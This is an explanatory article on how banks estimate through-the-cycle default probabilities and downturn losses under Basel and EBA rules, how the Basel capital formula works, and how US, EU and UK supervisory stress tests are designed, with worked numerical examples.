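Bank regulators have detailed rules for estimating a long-run average from a short record, because many large banks' capital requirements depend on such an average. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, sets these rules. Since 2004, its internal ratings-based (IRB) approach has let banks estimate their borrowers' probabilities of default (PDs) with their own models, if their supervisors approve. These PDs must be through-the-cycle, meaning calibrated to the average over good and bad years. A point-in-time PD is calibrated to current conditions, so it rises when a recession begins and falls when the recession ends.

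The current international requirements are in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, in effect since January 2023. For banks in the European Union, the European Banking Authority (EBA) covers each step in more detail in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), which have applied since 2021.

### Ranking borrowers and counting defaults

A bank starts by ranking its borrowers by risk and grouping similar ones. It puts companies that are not in default into at least seven grades. It puts consumer loans into pools, and has to consider at least the borrower's characteristics, the terms of the loan and whether payments are late. It can use a statistical model for this, as long as people check for relevant information the model leaves out.

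The bank then counts defaults. A borrower defaults by falling more than 90 days behind on a material debt, or earlier if the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely. (Supervisors may allow up to 180 days for some consumer products.) For each grade and year:

one-year default rate = borrowers who default during the year ÷ all non-defaulted borrowers at the start of the year

A borrower who repays in full in March still counts in the denominator of that year's default rate. But a loan made in February that defaults in November is left out of the rate entirely, which could matter a lot for a lender with short loans. The EBA tells banks to check for this bias. Rapid growth can also make a lender look safer than it is, because most of its loans are new and, in some markets, default rates peak several years after a loan is made. The Basel Committee wants banks to allow for this effect.

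The long-run average default rate is the plain mean of the yearly rates:

long-run average = (DR₁ + DR₂ + … + DR_T) ÷ T

Here DR_t is the default rate in year t and T is the number of years. Every year has the same weight, so a boom year in which the bank made four times as many loans doesn't dominate. EU banks may give recent years more weight for consumer loans if those years predict losses better, which moves the result toward a point-in-time estimate.

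Finally, the bank adjusts its model's PDs to match the long-run average default rate, either grade by grade or across a larger group of loans. Under the EBA guidelines, this step should not change the risk ranking of borrowers, except within a grade. Through-the-cycle calibration therefore corrects only the level of the predictions and can't fix a reversed ranking.

### When the record has too few bad years

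Basel requires at least five years of data from at least one source, and more if the bank has relevant older data. The data should include a representative mix of good and bad years. Five years are often not enough, since an expansion can last longer.

The EBA therefore asks banks to compare their record with economic indicators and to look for changes in the law or the business environment. If bad years are missing or too rare, the bank has to adjust the average. If they are too common, it may adjust the average, but only where the indicators correlate significantly with its default rates. The rules are deliberately stricter about lowering the average than about raising it. A bank that lowers it also has to compare the result with its five-year average and its average over all available years, and justify any figure below the higher of the two.

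The guidelines do not prescribe a formula for the adjustment. Suppose a bank has seven years of records on a pool of unsecured consumer loans, with a default rate of about 7% and no recession. From other lenders' experience, it concludes that one year in five is bad and that defaults double in a bad year. Its adjusted average is

0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 14% = 8.4%

If defaults triple in a bad year, the adjusted PD is 9.8%. The bank can't tell from its own data which figure is right, because both the frequency and the severity of bad years are estimated from outside that data. The adjustment is far better than leaving the PD at 7%, but it replaces a measurement with a judgment about which other lenders and earlier recessions are comparable.

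### The margin of conservatism

The bank next adds a margin of conservatism, an extra amount that reflects how wrong the estimate could be. The EBA guidelines divide it into three categories:

- Category A covers flaws in data and methods, such as missing default dates or an outdated rating.
- Category B covers changes in lending standards, debt collection, the market or the law, and any other source of extra uncertainty.
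- Category C covers general estimation error, the ordinary statistical uncertainty of an average.

The bank first corrects any known bias in either direction as well as it can. It then adds the three margins to the corrected estimate. Only C must be greater than zero. In the example, margins of 0.3 percentage points for A, 0.2 for B and 1.1 for C would raise the PD from 8.4% to 10.0%.

The size of category C depends heavily on what a bank treats as one observation. With 20,000 borrowers a year for seven years, a bank that treats every borrower as independent gets a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. But recessions hit many borrowers at once, so it makes more sense to treat each year as a single draw. If default rates vary from year to year as much as the Basel capital formula implies, the standard error is then about 1.1 points, roughly 15 times as large. The EBA's *Simplification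 and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026), a discussion paper, reports that banks calculate category C in very different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. It offers preliminary suggestions to standardize category C and to provide a simpler optional method for A and B.

Category B is the closest the procedure comes to an allowance for regime change. A bank that knows a new law will make debts harder to collect should add a margin for it before the effect shows up in its data. Under the guidelines, the margin should be proportionate to the uncertainty, but they cannot specify how large it should be for a change with no precedent.

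### Loss given default in a downturn

Lenders may also recover less from defaulted loans in a recession. If house prices fall, for example, a repossessed home sells for less. The Basel rules therefore treat loss given default (LGD) differently from PD and require an estimate that reflects a downturn wherever losses vary with the cycle.

A bank's estimate of the share of a balance it loses when a borrower defaults can't be lower than the long-run average, weighted by the number of defaults in each year. Suppose 100 borrowers default in a good year and the bank loses 50% of their balances, then 300 default in a bad year and it loses 70%. The average of the two years is 60%, but the average over the 400 defaults is 65%. The bank also has to consider whether 65% is too low for a year like the second one.

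The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/930* (2021) sets out a fixed procedure for EU banks to identify downturns. The bank collects indicators such as economic growth, unemployment and published default rates, plus household debt and disposable income for unsecured consumer loans. It finds the worst 12-month value of each over the past 20 years, and looks further back if those years were too mild to represent what might happen. The periods around these worst values are the downturn. Banks can choose among three methods of estimating LGD for the downturn. According to the EBA, they must compare the result with a simple reference value, the average LGD in the two individual years with the highest losses.

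The regulation distinguishes a downturn LGD, which is based on observed conditions, from a stress test, which may use conditions that have never occurred.

### The formula behind Basel capital

The procedure so far gives an average PD and a downturn LGD. To decide how much capital a bank needs, regulators also want to know how high defaults could go in a very bad year. The Basel formula for the stressed default rate is

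Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ · Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1−ρ)]

It comes from a simple model of borrowers. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) traces it to Robert Merton, who modeled a borrower as defaulting when its assets are worth less than its debts, and Oldrich Vasicek, who extended the idea to whole portfolios. Write borrower i's financial condition as

A_i = √(1−ρ) · ε_i − √ρ · Z

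Z measures how bad the economy is and is the same for everyone. ε_i is the borrower's own luck, such as keeping or losing a job. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The parts of the formula are as follows:

- Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this by turning a probability into a point on the curve.
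- Φ⁻¹(PD) is the default threshold. A borrower defaults if A_i falls below it, and the model sets it so that this happens at the average rate over all states of the economy.
- ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' conditions. At ρ = 0 only personal luck matters, and a large pool has the same default rate every year. The closer ρ is to 1, the more borrowers default together.
- Φ⁻¹(0.999), about 3.09, is a value of Z that the economy exceeds in only one year in a thousand.
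- Dividing by √(1−ρ) accounts for the fact that personal luck makes up only part of a borrower's condition.

With Z fixed at 3.09, the formula gives the probability that a borrower's individual luck is bad enough to cause default. In a large pool of small loans, individual luck averages out, so this probability is also the pool's default rate.

Basel sets ρ by type of loan. It is 0.15 for residential mortgages and 0.04 for credit cards and similar revolving credit. Other consumer loans, including unsecured personal loans with fixed payments, have a correlation that depends on PD:

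ρ = 0.03 · w + 0.16 · (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−35·PD)) / (1 − e^(−35))

Riskier borrowers get a lower correlation, on the theory that their defaults depend more on personal circumstances than on the economy. The correlation for these loans still varies with PD in the current risk-weight chapter of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*.

With a PD of 10%, w is about 0.97 and ρ about 0.034. The threshold Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.282, and √0.034 × 3.09 is about 0.569. Their sum is about −0.712, which becomes −0.725 after division by √(1 − 0.034). Φ(−0.725) is 0.234, so the stressed default rate is about 23%, or 2.3 times the average. The same calculation for other PDs gives:

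| Average PD | Correlation ρ | Stressed default rate | Multiple of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.122 | 9.1% | 9.1 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 16.8% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 0.034 | 23.4% | 2.3 |
| 15% | 0.031 | 30.8% | 2.1 |
| 20% | 0.030 | 37.8% | 1.9 |

Capital only has to cover the losses beyond the average, because a bank should pay for expected losses out of interest income and provisions (money it sets aside for bad loans). For these consumer loans:

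capital = LGD × (stressed default rate − PD)

At an LGD of 60%, that is 0.60 × 13.4%, or 8.1% of the amount lent. The hypothetical lender in the earlier example lent $20 million at an average PD of 10%. If its loans were treated as one pool, it would need about $1.6 million of capital on top of the $1.2 million of expected losses. Together these would cover the $2.4 million it lost when defaults doubled.

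### The case for point-in-time estimates

Accounting rules require a different approach. IFRS 9, the international standard for valuing loans, took effect in 2018. Its US counterpart, CECL (current expected credit losses), followed in 2020 for most large listed lenders and by 2023 for the rest. Both replaced rules under which a bank generally recorded a loss only once there was evidence that it had occurred. Critics blamed the old rules for late, inadequate provisions in the 2008 financial crisis.

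Under both IFRS 9 and CECL, a lender estimates future losses from past experience, current conditions and reasonable forecasts. For most healthy loans, a lender using IFRS 9 counts losses from defaults expected within twelve months, and it switches to lifetime losses once a loan's risk has risen significantly. A lender using CECL counts lifetime losses from the day it makes the loan. Neither standard requires a long-run average, although CECL requires lenders to revert to historical loss experience for years too distant to forecast.

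The main argument for the point-in-time approach is accuracy. Investors want to know what a bank's loans are worth today, and a lender setting interest rates needs to know how many of next year's borrowers will default. As the EBA notes, ratings that respond to the economy tend to predict each year's default rate better. Upstart follows the same logic when it builds the recent trend of its macro index into loan prices.

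A point-in-time PD is less suitable for setting capital because it makes the requirement lowest just before a downturn. Suppose the PD in the consumer-loan example is 5% in a boom and 20% in a recession. At an LGD of 60%, the formula would require capital of 7.1% of lending in the boom and 10.7% in the recession. The bank would have to raise the extra capital while losses were reducing what it already had. It might cut lending instead, which would deepen the recession. A through-the-cycle PD of 10% keeps the requirement at 8.1% throughout. It also suits the formula better, because the formula is designed to take an average PD and convert it to the PD for a bad year.

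In practice, banks make this choice mostly through how they assign grades. A bank might have one grade with a PD of 5% and another with a PD of 15%. If grades don't depend on economic conditions, borrowers keep the same grade in a recession, and more of them default than their grade's PD implies. If grades do depend on economic conditions, borrowers move from the 5% grade to the 15% grade, so the portfolio's average PD rises even if each grade's PD stays the same. Basel accepts business-cycle effects as a reason for moving borrowers between grades, so a bank can comply with the rule on long-run averages and still have capital requirements that rise in a recession.

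Through-the-cycle calibration is more stable, but it makes a backtest harder to interpret. Even a PD that is exactly right on average will be too high in most good years and too low in most bad ones. Under the formula's assumptions, a pool with a PD of 10% has a default rate above 13% about one year in six. A bank that sees 13% therefore can't tell from that year alone whether it was an ordinary bad year or the bank's average is out of date.

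I think the long-run average is the better input for sizing a buffer, because a bank can't easily raise capital in the middle of a crisis. The average doesn't work well for pricing next month's loan.

### Where the method breaks

Each step of the procedure depends on historical data. If a bank's own record contains no serious downturn, it can use data from other lenders or an earlier decade, but only if comparable borrowers went through a similar downturn. A lender with a new product or a new type of customer may have no such data to use. The 20-year window for downturn LGD is longer, and the European Commission chose it to cover at least two economic cycles, though two cycles provide only two observations of a recession.

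Banks that calibrate to a long-run average also assume that conditions will return to it. In Hamilton's model, the average weights the default rates of expansions and recessions by the time the economy spends in each, and gives no weight to a third regime that has never occurred. The European regulation on downturns makes this limit explicit by tying the length of a downturn to cyclical behavior "rather than structural changes in the economy leading to long-term effects". If a structural change raises a pool's usual default rate from 10% to 15%, the old average will be too low every year, and new data will correct it only slowly. After ten years at 10%, it takes ten years at 15% to bring the average to 12.5%.

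Another problem is that the capital formula represents the whole economy by one normally distributed number, Z, and extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution. For the 10% pool, the formula implies that defaults reach double their average only about once in 150 years. If Z instead follows a distribution with more frequent extremes, such as a Student's t with four degrees of freedom scaled to the same variance, the one-in-a-thousand value rises from 3.09 to 5.07 and the stressed default rate from 23% to roughly 36%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has a thousand years of loan data with which to choose between the two distributions.

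The result is just as sensitive to ρ. The Basel Committee chose consumer correlations that roughly reproduced capital figures at large international banks and supervisors' loss histories. Those data are more than twenty years old. If the true correlation for the 10% pool were 0.10 instead of 0.034, still well below the figure for mortgages, defaults would double about once in 16 years and the stressed rate would be 37%.

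Because it has a single factor, the formula also ignores concentration. The Committee wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, because accounting for the bank's other assets would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. It calibrated the formula to well-diversified banks and expects less diversified banks to account for the difference separately. A company that makes only one kind of loan to one kind of borrower is far less diversified than the formula assumes.

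The Committee knew the inputs would contain errors and chose the 99.9% level partly to allow for them. That is a reasonable defense of the formula as a way to set a buffer. It also means that one failure in a thousand years should not be taken as a literal prediction, because some of the apparent safety is there to absorb errors in the PD, the LGD and the model itself.

### How stable the estimates have been

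The EBA (2026) tracked how much estimates differed between banks from 2015 to 2024. Variation in PD estimates decreased for some types of lending. Variation in LGD estimates showed no clear trend or fell only slightly. Margins of conservatism and differences in collateral explained part of the variation.

Closer agreement is encouraging, since the EBA wrote its guidelines partly to remove unjustified differences between banks. But agreement does not show that the averages are stable or right, because banks that follow the same rules over the same mild decade could all arrive at the same PD, and it could be too low. A direct test would compare the PDs that banks estimated before a downturn with average default rates over the next full cycle. Such a test would be slow, and changes to the models would complicate it. The EBA reports that a non-negligible share of models still face material changes,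 planned or under way.

For the 10% pool, the formula implies that the yearly default rate has a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points. If years were independent, a five-year average would have a standard error of about 1.5 points and a 20-year average about 0.7. Two careful banks with identical borrowers but different five-year records could easily estimate average default rates of 8.5% and 11.5%. Bad years also tend to cluster, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

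That difference affects expected losses more than capital. At an LGD of 60%, capital is 7.7% of lending for the bank with the lower PD and 8.5% for the other, a gap of less than a percentage point. Expected losses are 5.1% and 6.9% of lending a year, a gap of 1.8 points, which could be most of the profit on a loan.

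## How a supervisory stress test works

In a supervisory stress test, an authority replaces the single number Z in the Basel formula with a specific severe recession, described quarter by quarter. It then estimates how much each large bank would lose in that recession and how much capital the bank would have left. The test doesn't require an estimate of how strongly borrowers' fortunes are correlated, but its results depend on the recession chosen and on the models that turn it into losses.

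### From scenario to capital requirement

The US test is the easiest to follow because the Federal Reserve publishes so much of it. Its June 2026 results covered 32 banks, each with at least $100 billion in assets (Federal Reserve, 2026). The largest banks take part every year and the rest every second year.

The first step is the scenario, a set of paths for the economy and financial markets. The Fed's severe scenarios for the last two tests were:

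| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment | up 5.9 points to 10% | up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Output, peak to trough | down 7.8% | down 4.6% |
| House prices | down 33% | down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | down 30% | down 39% |
| Share prices | down 50% | down 58% |
| Interest rate on 3-month government debt | down 4.3 points to 0.1% | down 3.6 points to 0.1% |
| Interest rate on 10-year government debt | down 3.3 points to 1.0% | down 1.8 points to 2.3% |

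Next, models turn these paths into losses. For many loans, they multiply the PD, the loss given default and the balance owed at default. The PD now depends on the scenario as well as the borrower. Suppose a credit card model, fitted to data from earlier recessions, multiplies a borrower's odds of default by 1.15 for each extra percentage point of unemployment. A rise of 5.5 points multiplies the odds by 1.15^5.5, or about 2.2, raising a 4% PD to roughly 8%.

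The scenario moves the model's inputs a long way, which is covariate shift, but the model still uses the relation between unemployment and default that it learned from old data. If a regime change alters that relation, the projected losses can be wrong even when unemployment follows the scenario exactly.

Other models project the losses on banks' trading positions after a sudden market shock, and the income banks would still earn from interest and fees after paying their expenses. The Fed then updates each bank's capital every quarter for nine quarters. Leaving out taxes and some smaller items:

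capital at the end of the quarter = capital at the start + income before losses − loan losses − trading and other losses

The main measure is common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital, essentially shareholders' equity. Regulators divide it by risk-weighted assets, in which safer assets count for less. According to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), US government debt counts at 0% of its value, most mortgages at 50% and most corporate loans at 100%.

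In the 2026 test, the 32 banks lost $708 billion, including $625 billion on loans and $37 billion on trading. Credit cards accounted for $203 billion. The banks also earned $719 billion before losses, so they roughly broke even over the nine quarters. Their combined CET1 ratio still fell from 12.8% to 11.2% before recovering to 12.7%, because the losses came earlier than the income. Banks must also set money aside for losses they expect later, which makes the low point come sooner. In this test it came in the fourth quarter.

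A bank can have high loan losses and still lose little capital. Synchrony, which specializes in credit cards, had the highest projected loan loss rate of the 32 banks, at 20.7%, but its CET1 ratio fell only from 12.6% to 12.5%. Card loans earn so much interest that the bank's projected income covered the losses. First Citizens had a lower loan loss rate, 8.6%, but its ratio fell from 11.2% to 6.7%, the lowest in the test.

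The Fed compares each bank's lowest ratio with a minimum of 4.5%, which all 32 cleared. The size of the fall also normally sets part of the bank's capital requirement for ordinary times, the stress capital buffer:

buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (largest fall in the CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends)

Dividends enter the formula as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) adds this buffer to the 4.5% minimum, along with a surcharge of at least 1% for banks important to the global financial system. A bank whose ratio drops below the total can keep operating, but it faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. The Fed publishes each bank's results.

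### A small bank in the 2026 scenario

A hypothetical bank has $10 billion in loans and $2 billion in government bonds. It is far too small for the real test, but the same steps apply. The loss rates below are the Fed's averages for each type of loan in 2026.

| Loans | Balance | Loss rate over nine quarters | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mortgages | $4 billion | 1.5% | $60 million |
| Commercial property | $2 billion | 8.8% | $176 million |
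| Business loans | $2 billion | 9.0% | $180 million |
| Credit cards | $1 billion | 17.1% | $171 million |
| Other consumer loans | $1 billion | 7.3% | $73 million |
| Total | $10 billion | 6.6% | $660 million |

The mortgages count at half their value and the bonds at zero, so risk-weighted assets are $8 billion. The bank starts with $880 million of CET1 capital, a ratio of 11%. It earns $40 million a quarter before losses. Over the nine quarters, that adds up to 3% of its assets, the same as the average in the Fed's test. The market shock costs it $20 million in the first quarter. In this simplified example, the bank records loan losses when they occur, pays no tax and keeps the same assets throughout.

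| Quarter | Income before losses | Loan losses | Trading losses | Capital at end | CET1 ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | | $880m | 11.00% |
| 1 | $40m | $50m | $20m | $850m | 10.63% |
| 2 | $40m | $80m | 0 | $810m | 10.13% |
| 3 | $40m | $110m | 0 | $740m | 9.25% |
| 4 | $40m | $120m | 0 | $660m | 8.25% |
| 5 | $40m | $110m | 0 | $590m | 7.38% |
| 6 | $40m | $80m | 0 | $550m | 6.88% |
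| 7 | $40m | $50m | 0 | $540m | 6.75% |
| 8 | $40m | $35m | 0 | $545m | 6.81% |
| 9 | $40m | $25m | 0 | $560m | 7.00% |

The bank's capital ratio falls 4.25 points, from 11% to a low of 6.75%, which is still above the 4.5% minimum. If the bank plans to pay $40 million in dividends over a year, or 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 4.25% plus 0.5%, or 4.75%. Adding the 4.5% minimum brings its total requirement to 9.25%. With a ratio of 11%, it could pay out another $140 million today without breaching that requirement.

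If a bank had the same business but a starting ratio of 9%, its ratio would fall to a low of 4.75%. That is above the minimum, but the bank's requirement would also be 9.25%, leaving it $20 million short. It could raise the money from shareholders, cut its planned dividends or lend less.

### Why the 2009 test was believed

The first US exercise had a more urgent purpose than setting buffers. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor and then at the Treasury, describes it in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) as an ad hoc measure to reverse a loss of confidence in US banks. Investors knew the banks had large mortgage losses but not how much each bank had lost, so they avoided all the banks.

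The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program covered the 19 largest US bank holding companies. Each bank estimated its losses for 2009 and 2010 under two scenarios, and supervisors checked and adjusted the estimates. In the harsher scenario, unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010, and supervisors projected about $600 billion of losses for the group. The two-year loan loss rate was 9.1%, higher than US banks had suffered in the 1930s. In May 2009 the supervisors published figures for each bank and announced that ten of the 19 needed to raise a total of about $75 billion.

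Publishing bad news about a weak bank is dangerous because its funders may withdraw their money before it can raise capital. A supervisor that cannot help such a bank has a strong reason to find every bank sound, and investors know it. In 2009 the Treasury had committed in advance to buy shares in any of the banks that could not raise enough capital privately within six months. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, emphasizes this public money in *Stress Testing During Times of War*. Because the government could cover a shortfall, supervisors were freer to report one, and investors could therefore believe the more favorable results too.

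Banks raised almost all the money from private investors. The Treasury's program for covering shortfalls closed that November without making an investment, and only GMAC, a car lender, received more public capital, through a separate program. The commitment may have worked partly by making private investors more willing to supply capital that the Treasury would otherwise have provided.

The effect of the money is hard to separate from everything else that happened that spring. Share prices had begun to recover in March, two months before the results, and the Fed and other agencies were already guaranteeing bank debt and lending on a large scale. The detail in the results also helped, since analysts could compare the loss rates with their own. Still, Judge's explanation accounts for why supervisors were willing to report that more than half the banks needed capital, which the detail alone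 does not.

### Three designs

After the crisis, authorities turned the emergency measure into a routine. They disagreed about who should run the models.

The Fed uses its own models in the stress test. Banks send in data on their loans, securities and income, and the Fed runs every bank's data through the same ones. A bank cannot lower its projected losses by choosing a more optimistic model, and the results are easy to compare. But an error in a shared model affects every bank at once, and a common model may miss what is unusual about a particular business.

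In the European Union, banks do most of the modeling. The EBA coordinates a test every two years and publishes a common scenario with detailed rules. Each bank projects its results over three years, assuming its balance sheet keeps the same size and mix of assets. The rules cap some kinds of income and set minimums for some losses. Supervisors, including the European Central Bank (ECB) for the euro area's largest banks, then challenge results that look too favorable. The EBA has also moved some income projections from the banks' models to central models. Its 2025 test covered 64 banks, whose combined CET1 ratio fell by 3.7 points in the adverse scenario.

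A bank's own model can use details that no supervisor collects, such as the terms of individual loans to shipping companies. But the bank also benefits if the model predicts low losses. Supervisors must check whether a low loss estimate comes from safer loans or an overly optimistic model, which takes a lot of work across dozens of banks.

The Bank of England combines the two methods. The largest UK banks submit their own projections, and the Bank adjusts them using its own models, comparisons between banks and judgment. Unlike in the EU test, banks' balance sheets can change during the scenario. Banks can also propose actions such as cutting costs, but the Bank of England decides which would be realistic in a crisis. Allowing these changes makes the test closer to how a bank would behave, but it also makes the results depend on more assumptions.

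| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who projects losses | The Fed | Mostly banks, under EBA rules | Banks, then the Bank of England adjusts |
| Balance sheet | Roughly constant | Constant | Can change with the scenario |
| Main use | Sets a capital buffer by formula | Informs each supervisor's capital guidance | Informs capital buffers |

These designs also differ in how directly a result determines a bank's capital requirement. A US bank can calculate its buffer from the published fall in its capital ratio. European supervisors combine the result with their other findings about the bank, which lets them allow for a flaw in the test but makes the requirement harder for the bank and its investors to predict.

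### Choosing how severe the scenario is

A test that is too mild provides no information, since every bank passes. If the scenario is extremely severe, banks have to hold capital against events that may never come, and they may lend less as a result. Statistics alone can't determine the right severity, because the data contain so few deep recessions.

In the Fed's scenario, unemployment peaks at 10% or at 3 to 5 points above its starting level, whichever is higher. The 3-to-5-point range is based on severe US recessions since the Second World War. Under this rule, unemployment has to rise by 5.5 points if it starts at 4.5%, but only by 3 to 5 points if it starts at 8%. The shock is therefore largest when the economy is strong, so banks have to build capital before a downturn instead of during one. Through-the-cycle default probabilities serve a similar purpose.

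This rule leaves the other variables largely free. Unemployment reached 10% in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, but the fall in output shrank from 7.8% to 4.6%, while commercial property and share prices fell further. The 2026 scenario was harsher for a lender to office owners and somewhat milder for a mortgage lender, so it makes little sense to call either scenario harsher overall.

Some risks may be missing from the scenario. The Levy Economics Institute criticizes the Fed for assuming that interest rates fall whenever unemployment rises. In a recession caused by rising costs, such as an energy shock, the Fed might keep rates high to fight inflation. Borrowers would default while the banks' bonds lost value, and depositors might move their money to get better returns. The small bank above has $2 billion of bonds. If they lose 5% of their value for every point that rates rise, selling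 them after a two-point increase would cost the bank $200 million, or 2.5 points of its capital ratio.

In the Bank of England's 2025 scenario, its main interest rate rose to 8% while UK unemployment climbed to 8.5%. The Fed also ran exploratory exercises with rising rates in 2024, but they did not affect any bank's capital requirement. A single scenario for setting buffers is simple to explain and compare, and falling rates are a reasonable guess for most recessions. But if rates fall in that scenario, it gives banks no reason to hold capital against a recession in which rates rise.

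### Sensitivity analysis and reverse stress tests

Sensitivity analysis is the cheapest way to look beyond a single scenario. The tester changes one assumption, keeps the rest the same and measures the effect. For the small bank:

- If every loan loss is 10% higher, the lowest CET1 ratio falls from 6.75% to 6.0%.
- If income before losses is 10% lower, the lowest ratio is 6.4%.

The bank's result is about twice as sensitive to an error in loan losses as to an equal percentage error in income, so a developer with limited time should check the loss models first. But testing each error separately misses their combined effect. In a recession, customers who stop paying also stop producing interest income, so both errors are likely to occur together. Applying both lowers the lowest ratio to about 5.6%.

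In a reverse stress test, the tester first defines failure and then asks what conditions would cause it. If failure means a CET1 ratio of 4.5%, the small bank can lose $520 million. With its income and trading losses unchanged, loan losses would have to be about 29% higher in every quarter than in the scenario to reach that ratio. That margin is uncomfortably small, given how rough loss models are.

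Usually more than one set of conditions can cause the same failure. For example, the bank would suffer a smaller loss of $240 million, or three percentage points of the ratio, in a recession with five sixths of the scenario's loan losses, which is a milder version of the test it has already taken. It would also lose that much if interest rates rose 2.4 points and it had to sell all its bonds, even with no unusual defaults.

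The ECB chose a reverse stress test for its 2026 exercise on geopolitical risk, which covers the 110 banks it supervises directly. It specified the outcome, a fall of at least three percentage points in the CET1 ratio, and asked each bank to find the geopolitical events most likely to cause it. A bank that lends to exporters might consider a trade war, while one that relies on a few foreign funders might consider sanctions. Banks also had to describe the effects on their funding. The ECB planned to use the answers to judge how well banks understand their risks, and did not expect the results to change its capital guidance directly.

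An authority that sets the scenario can test every bank against the same events, but it may choose the wrong ones. In a reverse test, each bank has to find its own weak points, and it can't report one that nobody there has imagined. It may also prefer to report a remote disaster rather than a likely one that would embarrass its managers. The results are hard to compare because each bank describes different events, and a reverse test does not by itself give the probability of any of them. Reverse tests are therefore better suited to finding weaknesses than to setting capital requirements.

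### The Fed's changes in 2025 and 2026

For years, US banks complained that they could not see the models that determined their requirements and that the results varied too much. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would revise the test, and several business groups sued it the same month. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, the groups argued that the test's opacity violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules.

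The Fed responded in April 2025 by proposing to average each bank's results over two years. In October it published its models and proposed asking every year for public comment on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. The plan also included guides for additional scenario variables, which would limit the freedom that the unemployment rule leaves (Federal Reserve, 2025).

The 2026 scenarios were the first that the public could comment on in advance. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* counts five comments. In February 2026 the Fed adopted scenarios substantially similar to its proposal. It also froze banks' existing stress capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones from models that incorporated public feedback (Federal Reserve, 2026). The June 2026 results therefore did not change any bank's buffer.

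Barr voted against the freeze, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) that it left buffers at outdated levels and that the Fed should use the new test, which reflected banks' latest risks.

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed finalized the changes on September 30, 2026, by a vote of six to one. The Fed will invite comment on scenarios and material model changes every year. Averaging starts in 2028, so that it uses only results from models that have been open to comment. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, 鲍's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the worse one will count. The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half, with no material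 effect on their overall level.

Bank trade groups welcomed the rules and said openness would make the test more accurate and help banks plan. Barr cast the only vote against the rules. He had already objected in October 2025, warning in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) that disclosure would let banks game the test and turn it into "an ossified exercise".

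A simplified case illustrates the claim about volatility. Suppose a bank's results vary randomly around a fixed level, independently from year to year. This year's two-year average and last year's share one test, so the requirement changes by half the difference between the newest test and the one from two years earlier. The typical yearly change is therefore exactly half what it would be without averaging.

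If results follow a trend, averaging also delays the response. The largest fall in the combined CET1 ratio was 2.8 points in the 2024 test, 1.8 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026, though the set of banks changed each year. The last two average 1.7, so averaging would currently make requirements slightly stricter than using the newest test alone. The Levy Economics Institute attributes the decline to higher projected income, not lower losses, and expects the delay to become harmful once the trend reverses. If the small bank's fall grew from 4.25 points in one test to 6.25 in the next, its buffer would at first rise by one point instead of two. The second point would be added a year later if the next test gave the same result, and a recession might start before then.

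## Whether bank methods would have caught the 2022 losses

Investment funds held most of the loans that missed their targets in 2022, and no rule required those funds to use a through-the-cycle PD or pass a stress test. Replaying the loans under each bank method gives a rough idea of how much difference it would have made. The default rates, interest rates and loss rates in the replay are illustrative, though some are close to Upstart's published figures.

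### The loans of 2021 at three prices

Suppose that in 2021 a lender expects 10% of a group of borrowers to default within a year, while government support is holding defaults to 0.7 times their average rate. In an average year, 10% ÷ 0.7, or 14.3%, of the same borrowers would default. If support then ends and prices rise, and defaults climb to 1.5 times their average rate, 1.5 × 14.3%, or 21.4%, of the borrowers would default.

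The 1.5 is realistic, since Upstart (2026) reports that its macro index peaked at 1.68 in January 2024. The 0.7 is more of a guess, although Upstart's defaults in 2020 were about half what its model predicted.

Suppose also that each loan lasts one year, that defaulters pay no interest, and that the lender loses 60% of the balance when a borrower defaults. Then:

return = interest rate × (1 − default rate) − 60% × default rate

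The lender aims for a 7.5% return, Upstart's target for late 2021, and sets the interest rate to produce that return at the default rate it expects.

| Default rate used in the price | Interest rate | Actual ÷ expected defaults | Return if defaults stay at 10% | Return at 21.4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (current conditions) | 15.0% | 2.1 | 7.5% | −1.1% |
| 14.3% (long-run average) | 18.8% | 1.5 | 10.9% | 1.9% |
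| 17.9% (average plus a 25% margin) | 22.2% | 1.2 | 14.0% | 4.6% |

All three lenders miss the target. Using the long-run average closes about a third of the gap between target and result, and adding a 25% margin closes another third. That margin is fairly generous, since the margins of conservatism in the earlier bank example came to about 19%.

The cautious lender would have struggled to charge these higher rates. In 2021 a borrower who could get 15% elsewhere had no reason to accept 22.2%, so the lender would have made far fewer loans, which alone would have limited its losses. But many of the borrowers who did accept 22.2% would have been people other lenders had turned down, so their default rate could have been higher than 21.4%.

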